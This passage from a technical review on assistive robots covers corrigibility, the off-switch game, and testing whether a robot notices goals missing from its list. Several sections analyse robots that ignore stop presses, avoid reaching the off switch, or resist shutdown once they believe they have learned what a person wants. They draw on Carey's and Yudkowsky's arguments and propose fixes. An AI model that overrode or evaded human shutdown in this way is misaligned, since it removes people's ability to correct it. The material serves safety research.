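p / (1 − p) > [e / (1 − e)] · (G / L)

With a gain of 40, a loss of 60 and mistakes 10% of the time, the robot waits only if p is above 6.9%. (Above about 86%, it would switch itself off.)

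In the running example, suppose the woman is steering a small robot by joystick and has taken it four metres south. The robot considers only A and B as possible goals, is 96% sure of A and is about to drive there by itself. Driving to A is worth +40 if A is her goal and −60 if it isn't, so the robot will choose to act rather than wait as long as p, its probability that A is not her goal, is below 40%. She presses a stop button that the robot's software can ignore, which raises p from 4% to 27%, so the robot still chooses to act. If it treats a second press as independent evidence, p rises to 77% and it gives up on A. It then concludes that her goal is B, although she is heading south to C.

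A robot with only A on its list would never give up, because its p starts at zero and stays there.

### When the right goal is listed but improbable

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a correction can fail even when the true goal is on the robot's list. A person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already in place. Shape 1 needs two more at the side, while shape 2 needs one at the side and one on top.

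Suppose she wants shape 1, and the robot gives that shape a probability of 20%. She puts a block at the side. A robot that expects her simply to do the task assumes that someone who wants shape 1 would always do this, and someone who wants shape 2 would do it half the time. Its belief in shape 1 rises only to 33%, so it puts its own block on top and completes shape 2. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts one at the side and again completes shape 2. Whenever this robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, she cannot prevent the mistake.

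Their method makes the robot expect her to choose blocks that show which shape she wants. If she wanted shape 2, she would put her block on top, because that would leave no doubt. The robot therefore takes a block at the side to mean shape 1, whatever it believed before. They prove that the method gives the best possible result in games where each goal has its own signalling action and taking that action loses no reward.

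The analysis assumes that the person is perfectly rational and that the robot's list of goals is complete. If she wants a third shape that isn't on the list but also starts with a block at the side, the same reasoning makes the robot certain of shape 1 after a single block. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot of this kind is more responsive to the person even when its model of her is inaccurate. That helps when she can signal the right goal, but it doesn't help her signal a goal the robot lacks. She could do something that fits neither shape, such as placing a block far away. They note that a robot would typically then lose confidence and not act, as with the low β described earlier.

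### Obedience with missing and superfluous features

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) tested how having the wrong features affects a robot's obedience. In each round of the simulation, a noisily rational person orders one of ten actions, which differ in ten features. The robot estimates her feature weights from all her orders so far, then decides whether to obey. The researchers measured how often it obeyed and how much more reward it earned than a robot that always obeys.

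With the right features, the robot earned more reward than one that always obeys, because it learned to ignore the person's mistakes. With features missing, it obeyed less often than it should have and could earn less than the always-obedient robot. With unnecessary features added, it obeyed more often than with the right features and still earned more than the always-obedient robot.

An extreme case shows why missing features reduce obedience. If the robot knows only one feature, the best action is always the one with the most or the least of it, depending on the sign of the weight. The robot can't explain an order for any of the other eight actions, so it treats the order as a mistake. Extra features protect the person by giving the robot more ways to explain an order, even though a long list of places made it slower to identify a goal.

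Milli and colleagues also built a check for missing features:

1. The robot obeys the first ten orders, whatever it infers from them.
2. For each order, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone.
3. It checks whether it would have chosen the same action with those weights.
4. If it would have disagreed too often, it obeys every later order. Otherwise it starts to use its own judgement.

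If the robot's model includes all the relevant features, nearly every order should pass the check, because some set of weights usually makes the ordered action the best one. If the model has only one feature and the person's choices depend entirely on the others, about two in ten orders would pass. In the simulations, the check improved results when features were missing and made them no worse in the long run when none were.

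The check works because the robot uses maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that best fit the orders and ignores any prior. A robot with a strong prior might disagree with a sensible first order even if it had every feature. Maximum likelihood also meant the robot's actions didn't depend on how noisy it assumed the person was, which is in line with Skalse and Abate's result about a wrong β. The simulated people behaved as the robot's model assumed, except for the features, so the study doesn't show how often the check would give a false alarm with real people.

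### Errors that the robot cannot notice

The check looks for only one kind of error. Carey (2017) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a robot remains unsafe with respect to any other kind. Suppose the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one, so it records both as the same action. The person orders the good one every time, and the robot predicts her orders perfectly. Once it starts to use its own judgement, it always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot has learned to ignore the off switch and still passes the check.

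Carey's main example is a sign error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it prefers that action whatever the person orders and whatever it learns about θ. In the 5% of cases where the sign is wrong and θ is 1, the result is worth −50 to her, which is enough to make the average result negative even if she gives the best possible orders.

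Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot values being off at 0 and the risky action at 2 or more under every θ it considers. Its uncertainty about θ therefore gives it no reason to obey. Carey notes that a wrong prior or discount rate can cause similar failures. Leaving the person's goal off the robot's list is one kind of wrong prior, because it gives that goal zero probability.

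Carey then considers a robot that a designer has hard-coded to shut down on command. The person orders the safe action and shuts the robot down if it disobeys, which gives an average of 0.9. But if there is a path on which she can't reach the switch, the faulty robot takes that path. Carey examines two ways to prevent this:

- Give the robot a large reward for shutting down. Working robots then shut down too, and she gets nothing from them.
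- Pay the robot exactly what it would have earned by continuing from the point where she can press the switch. This works if avoiding that point costs the robot a little, but fails if avoiding it brings even a small gain.

These cases show that the guarantee in the off-switch game depends on the part of the robot most likely to be wrong when a goal is missing, though they don't show how often such errors occur.

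### A robot that has finished learning

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a robot's uncertainty about what a person wants protects that person only while the robot can't resolve it by itself. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with an AI that is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI could let itself be switched off, since people know better than it does what they want. But it calculates that it would do better to resist, find out what they want, and then produce that.

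The same is true in the off-switch example. If the person makes mistakes 10% of the time, waiting for her decision is worth 19.2. If the robot could disable the switch, find out whether the action is worth +40 or −60, and then decide, it would expect 24. It would therefore defer only if finding out reduced that expected value by more than 4.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their game, in which the person's decision is the only source of information about U.

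If the true objective is among the candidates and the robot's model of people is right, a robot that has finished learning knows what the person wants, and it serves her by overriding her when she mistakenly presses the off switch. If either condition fails, the robot ends up with the candidates that come closest to fitting her behaviour, as Berk's theorem describes, and it sees no reason to let her correct them. A robot that can foresee this also has a reason to resist being switched off before it has finished learning.

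Stuart Russell, who helped develop the off-switch game, replied that a method for learning people's values is still a major advance, just as having an algorithm for square roots is better than guessing them. Yudkowsky agreed that such a method is probably much simpler than a full description of human values. But he answered that if an AI learns the wrong values, having learned them from people doesn't make it any easier to switch off. Russell also maintains that the AI would let itself be switched off, because it starts with a weak prior and becomes certain only gradually.

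Russell's argument works if the robot's prior is broad enough to include what people want, but Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can write such a prior. When a robot has only a short list of places or features, the list often does leave out what the person wants, and the robot can finish learning in seconds.

### Whether "none of these" restores deference

A reserve hypothesis seems to provide the missing doubt. With it, after four steps south, the robot assigned 45.6% to A, 1.8% to B and 52.6% to "none of these". To decide whether to wait, the robot also needs the value of driving to A if none of its goals is right. The reserve hypothesis doesn't supply this value, labeled v in the table.

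| v | Drive to A at once | Wait, if she judges unlisted goals as well as listed ones | Wait, if she presses at random when her goal is unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 22.4 | 21.0 | 18.9 |
| 0 | 17.2 | 16.3 | 16.3 |
| −10 | 11.9 | 15.8 | 13.7 |
| −60 | −14.4 | 13.2 | 0.5 |

If v is zero or positive, the robot overrides her even though it calculates that her goal is probably missing from its list. It waits only if v is below about −2, or below about −3 if she presses at random. To make the robot wait, a designer therefore has to assume that help toward a wrong goal does harm on average. That assumption is reasonable for an arm that pulls against its user, but less reasonable when most unlisted goals are close to listed ones.

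The designer also has to specify how the person would use the stop button if her goal were unlisted, because a reserve that only predicts random steps doesn't cover button presses. If the designer assumes random presses and a v below −62, the robot switches itself off instead of waiting for the person's decision, because it would learn too little from that decision.

Another assumption is that some reserve remains. Suppose the robot has added C with a replay and is 99.8% sure of it after eight steps south. If it is wrong again, because she is heading for a place beyond C, it will ignore her first two presses and stop at the third. A minimum reserve would prevent this. With the gains, losses and mistakes assumed here, 7% is enough to make the robot stop at the first press. Fu and colleagues' cap of 95% on any one goal would leave only 5%, which is slightly too little. The right minimum depends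 on the stakes and on how often the robot expects her to be wrong.

*The Specification Trap (2025)* distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function a person has from uncertainty about whether she has one at all. "None of these" could mean that she wants something unlisted, or that no fixed objective describes what she wants. In the second case there is no true v to estimate, and a designer who picks a number is deciding how readily the robot should obey.

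### Keeping the stop command separate

Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even when the rest of the robot's model is wrong. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, develops a related idea mathematically, giving the robot five separate objectives: deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss of deference. Keeping the switch usable also ranks above the task, which addresses Carey's example of a robot that avoids the switch. Nayebi proves that accepting correction and producing a benefit are logically independent, so a robot that always stops on command may still be useless.

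In *The Oversight Game (2025)*, the AI's incentive to accept correction also doesn't come from its uncertainty. The AI chooses between acting and asking, and learns from rewards when to ask. The off-switch game is a special case of this game with a single decision.

The simplest way to make a robot arm accept correction is a rule that a stop command halts it whatever it believes, just as a robot in shared autonomy can return control without knowing the person's goal. The robot can still use the command as evidence when it decides what to do next. Under this rule, a mistaken press delays the robot by a few seconds, and the robot can't ignore a correct press because of a wrong belief. The planner must also forbid any route that takes the robot out of reach of the stop command, because a robot that counts being stopped as a loss would otherwise have a reason to choose such a route.

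## Testing whether a robot notices and learns missing goals

A working stop command limits the harm a robot can do with a wrong goal, but the robot's builder still needs to know how often it misses a new goal and how long it takes to notice one. Most user studies can't measure either, because every participant wants something on the robot's list. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers usually test collaborative robots in simplified conditions and have not verified how well they handle unpredictable human movement. A more direct test is to remove a goal from the list and have people pursue it anyway.

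### Hiding one goal at a time

1. Choose about six goals that people might want. In each round, delete one from the robot's list, and continue until each goal has had its turn.
2. Set the alarm threshold using one group of people, then freeze it and test a different group.
3. Have each person pursue all six goals in random order, without saying which one is missing.
4. Run some trials with careful users and some with clumsy ones, for example people steering with their weaker hand.
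5. Repeat some trials without any help from the robot, as a baseline.
6. Let people teach the missing goal, then rerun the trials with the longer list.

Every goal is on the list in some rounds and missing in others, so a difference in the results can't come from one goal being harder to reach. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* made a similar comparison with 18 people, giving a standard assistance method the correct goals in one task and incomplete or inaccurate goals in others.

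Assigning the goals gives the tester a right answer to compare with the robot's inference. *Human irrationality* points out that researchers can't observe a real person's reward function, and that asking her for it requires further assumptions about her. But assigning a destination doesn't determine how she prefers to get there, so a test for missing features must also assign that preference.

The clumsy trials are necessary because a detector tested only on careful users might treat every beginner as someone with a new goal.

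If a robot only predicts where people will walk, the builder can record each walk once and replay it with different goals deleted from the robot's list. In shared autonomy, people have to repeat the trials because the robot's help changes the path.

### Where to put the hidden goal

A hidden goal far from all the others makes the test too easy. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, placed a hidden goal midway between two known goals. A standard Bayesian predictor underestimated the probability that the person would walk straight ahead to it, and the simulated robot collided with her.

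The running example shows how much the location matters. The robot's list again contains A, B and "none of these". The last option starts at 10%, and the robot raises an alarm when it passes 50%. For the diagonal goals, the woman alternates steps in two directions.

| Hidden goal | When the robot raises the alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 m south-west | After 4 steps |
| 10 m south | After 4 steps |
| 10 m south-east | Not before she arrives, when "none of these" is at 27% |
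| 10 m north-east, between A and B | Not before she arrives, when it is at 15% |
| 20 m east, beyond A | After 20 steps, as she arrives |

A builder who tested only the southern and south-western goals would conclude that the detector needs four steps. Test reports should therefore give results for each location separately, because an average depends on how many easy locations the tester chose.

### What to measure

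| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| False alarms | Share of known-goal trials with at least one alarm, separately for careful and clumsy users |
| Missed goals | Share of hidden-goal trials that end without an alarm |
| Delay | Time from when the person sets off for the hidden goal until the alarm |
| Harm before detection | Extra time, effort and collisions compared with the same person steering alone |
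| Teaching effort | Minutes and demonstrations needed before help with the new goal is better than no help |
| Old goals | Performance on the known goals before and after the addition |

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which tests robot failure detectors, also counts alarms per run instead of per time step. This matters because if a robot checks 20 times during a task and each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it would interrupt 18% of tasks if the checks were independent.

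A detector that fails to notice many missing goals can still have a short average delay, because the average usually leaves out the goals it didn't notice. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports an average delay of 0.98 seconds from the onset of a failure, counting only the failures its system detected. It also reports that the system detected 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. A test of whether a robot notices missing goals needs to report the delay, the detection rate and the false alarm rate.

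The threshold affects all of them. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) therefore varies the false-alarm setting from 1% to 100% and plots accuracy against detection time. A builder can use such a plot to choose a setting, but should choose it before the final test.

Huang and colleagues set their threshold using only successful runs. They record the highest warning score in each of N runs, sort these scores from lowest to highest, and choose the one in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate. For α = 5%, this requires at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest score. The method guarantees this rate only if later runs resemble those used to set the threshold, so the guarantee does not extend to people with a tremor if the threshold was set with students.

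Teaching effort is easiest to judge by comparing it with the time it saves. If five demonstrations take 30 seconds each and the robot's help then saves 5 seconds per use, the person has to use the new goal 30 times to save as much time as she spent teaching it.

Builders can easily forget to retest the old goals after adding new ones. Zurek and colleagues retested only the new tasks after their robot had learned them, so their study doesn't show whether the robot became worse at helping with the old goal. In *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021), participants did two new tasks nine times each, then returned to the original reaching tasks with the updated model.

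The right statistical test here is a non-inferiority test. The builder decides in advance how much worse the result may be, then checks whether the data rule out a larger loss. Finding no significant difference is much weaker evidence that the loss is acceptable, especially in a small study. Zurek and colleagues used a non-inferiority test to compare their method with standard blending on the known goal.

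### How often the robot would interrupt

Suppose a robot takes part in 1,000 interactions, and the person has a new goal in 5% of them. Its detector catches 90% of new goals and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other interactions.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New goal | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Known goal | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |

The robot raises about 93 alarms, or one for every 11 interactions, and slightly more than half are false. Someone who uses it 30 times a day would get nearly three alarms a day. If new goals made up only 1% of interactions, about 85% of the alarms would be false.

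Balanced accuracy, a common summary measure, doesn't reveal this problem. It averages the detection rate and the share of known-goal trials without an alarm, and it is 92.5% in both cases. It doesn't depend on how often new goals occur, so a builder also has to estimate that frequency from everyday use.

Axelsson found the same problem in systems that detect attacks on computers, where the false-alarm rate limits how useful a detector can be (*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*). For 90% of its alarms to be correct, the robot could raise only five false alarms in 950 interactions, or about 0.5%. Catching every new goal instead of 90% would add only five correct alarms.

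How low the rate needs to be depends on what the robot does after an alarm. Handing back control for a few seconds is a minor interruption, but asking for five demonstrations is a serious one. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a study of imperfect warning systems, misses were harmful enough to justify more false alarms, and a ratio of four false alarms to one miss improved performance. The robot in the example has a ratio of more than nine to one, which may still be acceptable if it only hands back control.

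A robot can also wait for more evidence before it asks the person to teach it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal. The collaborative robot in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) waits briefly in this way. If its belief in a task stays above 80% for less than two seconds, it treats this as a false positive or a passing movement.

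Suppose the robot hands back control at every alarm but asks for demonstrations only after alarms on two attempts at the same task. If alarms on the two attempts were independent, it would make about 40 correct requests and 2 false ones per 1,000 tasks. A clumsy user would get more false requests, because whatever bent her path on the first attempt will probably bend it again on the second.

### How soon a robot could notice

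Trials show the delay only for the movements people happened to make. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) instead calculate how quickly a robot could learn something across all the movements a person might make. They treat the person's position and the robot's belief as parts of the system's state. Each action the person takes changes her position and, through Bayes' rule, the robot's belief. They then use reachability analysis, a method from control theory, to calculate which combinations of position and belief are possible and how soon.

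To study model failure, they give the robot two explanations. With β = 1 the person is following its model, and with β = 0 the model explains nothing. The target is any state in which the robot gives β = 0 a probability of at least 90%. The algorithm works backwards in time with

V_t(z) = min{ l(z), min over u of V_{t+Δt}(f(z, u)) }

Here z is the combined state, u is the person's action and f gives the next combined state. The function l measures the distance to the target and is zero or less inside it. If V is zero or less for a starting state, some sequence of actions reaches the target in the time available. The shortest time for which this holds is the best case for detection.

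In the running example, suppose the robot knows only A and starts with equal belief in β = 0 and β = 1. If the woman walks west, directly away from A, the robot's belief in β = 0 reaches 92% after two steps. If she walks south, this takes five steps. If she walks to the south-eastern goal, the belief is only 62% when she arrives. The robot therefore needs at least two steps to notice a missing goal, and it would take much longer to notice some real goals or miss them entirely.

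Bajcsy and colleagues did this calculation for a simulated bookstore, where the robot modelled the person as heading for the door. The robot received an observation every 0.45 seconds and initially assigned both explanations equal probability. Across 1,010 starting positions, the best-case time ranged from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, or two to six observations. At the modelled walking speed of 0.6 metres per second, the person would walk between half a metre and 1.6 metres in that time.

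The robot detected a missing goal quickly when the person was in the open space near the door, because they could walk directly away from the door. Detection was slow in a cramped corner, where every move that avoided a collision could also have been the start of a route to the door. The researchers conclude that robots should be more cautious around people in cramped spaces.

In tests with 121 starting positions and eight starting beliefs, a robot with more initial confidence in its model took longer to detect that the model was wrong. In the running example, starting with 90% confidence in the model raises the best-case detection time from two steps to four.

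These times are lower bounds, so a builder can use them to rule out a design but not to approve one. If wrong help could cause harm within one second and the best-case time is two seconds, the builder needs to change the robot before recruiting anyone to test it.

Replacing the inner minimum with a maximum in the same method gives a worst case, in which the person delays the robot's learning as long as possible. The calculation must then limit her actions, because otherwise she might hide her goal indefinitely. Bajcsy and colleagues calculated this worst case for a self-driving car that had to tell whether another driver would turn left or go straight. Both goals were on the car's list, so the result doesn't give a worst case for missing goals.

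When the car started with equal belief in both and committed to one after a fixed 0.33 seconds, the average closest distance between the cars was −0.76 metres, which means they overlapped. When it waited for the calculated worst-case time, the average was 0.55 metres with a standard deviation of 0.77 metres, so some of those runs may still have ended in collisions.

Bansal and colleagues had earlier calculated the shortest and longest times a robot would need to stop wrongly doubting its model of a person. If the robot starts out 90% sure that the person is moving randomly, when she is actually moving as the model predicts, it needs between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to become 90% sure of the model. A builder can use such a calculation to estimate how long the robot would stay needlessly cautious after a false alarm.

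### Why simulated people can flatter the result

Simulated people cost little to use and don't get tired. But if the simulation generates their behavior from the robot's own model of people, the test leaves out errors in that model, which are a major cause of false alarms.

Suppose a simulated woman walks to A with β = 1, the value the robot assumes. On average, each early step multiplies the odds of A over "none of these" by about 1.26. If she is clumsier, with β = 0.3, each early step multiplies those odds by about 0.91, even though she is still going to A. The longer she wanders, the more likely the robot is to decide wrongly that her goal isn't on its list. A test that uses only β = 1 would miss this problem.

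Simulations are more useful if the simulated people break the robot's assumptions. Hong and colleagues, for example, stopped training some of their simulated Lunar Lander players early, so that they played like learners. A tester can also simulate people who are short-sighted, misjudge how the arm moves or change their minds. But the tester still has to think of each mistake, so simulations are best for finding failures before testing the robot with people.

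### What a small user study can show

One participant is enough to show that a failure can happen. If the arm pulls someone away from her goal and can't detect the problem, the builder has something to fix, even if the arm does well on average. A small study can also detect a large difference between two methods if every participant tries both.

A small test can't show that a failure is rare. If 12 people each do one hidden-goal trial and the robot detects all 12 goals, its true detection rate could still be as low as 78% (the one-sided 95% confidence limit). To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, a builder needs 59 independent trials with no false alarms, or 93 trials with only one.

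Repeated trials with the same people provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Twelve people doing ten trials each give 120 results, but if the correlation between results from the same person is 0.3, they provide only about as much evidence as 32 independent trials.

Small studies can also miss real differences. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) calculated that detecting a weak but consistent preference 80% of the time would take about 37 people comparing four systems, or 30 comparing five. It cites a median sample of 20 for user studies at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024) estimated that its own 25-person experiment would clearly support its hypothesis only 41% of the time. In a follow-up experiment, the figure for one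 measure in the difficult condition was 90.3%, so a small sample can be enough when the effect is large.

The choice of participants matters as much as their number, so a builder of assistive arms has to include people who would use one.

### An acceptance checklist

A reviewer should accept the robot only if the builder can show that:

- the hidden goals included some beside, between and beyond the known ones, with separate results for each location;
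- different people set the threshold and took the test, and both groups included clumsy users;
- the false-alarm and detection rates come with confidence limits that account for repeated trials;
- the expected number of interruptions per day is acceptable, given how often people have new goals;
- the best-case detection time is shorter than the time in which wrong help could cause harm;
- help toward a wrong goal stayed within a harm limit set in advance, for the worst-affected participant as well as on average;
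- people will use a new goal often enough to recover the time they spend teaching it;
- performance on the old goals stayed within a margin set in advance after the addition;
- the stop command worked in every trial, including those where the robot was confident of a wrong goal.
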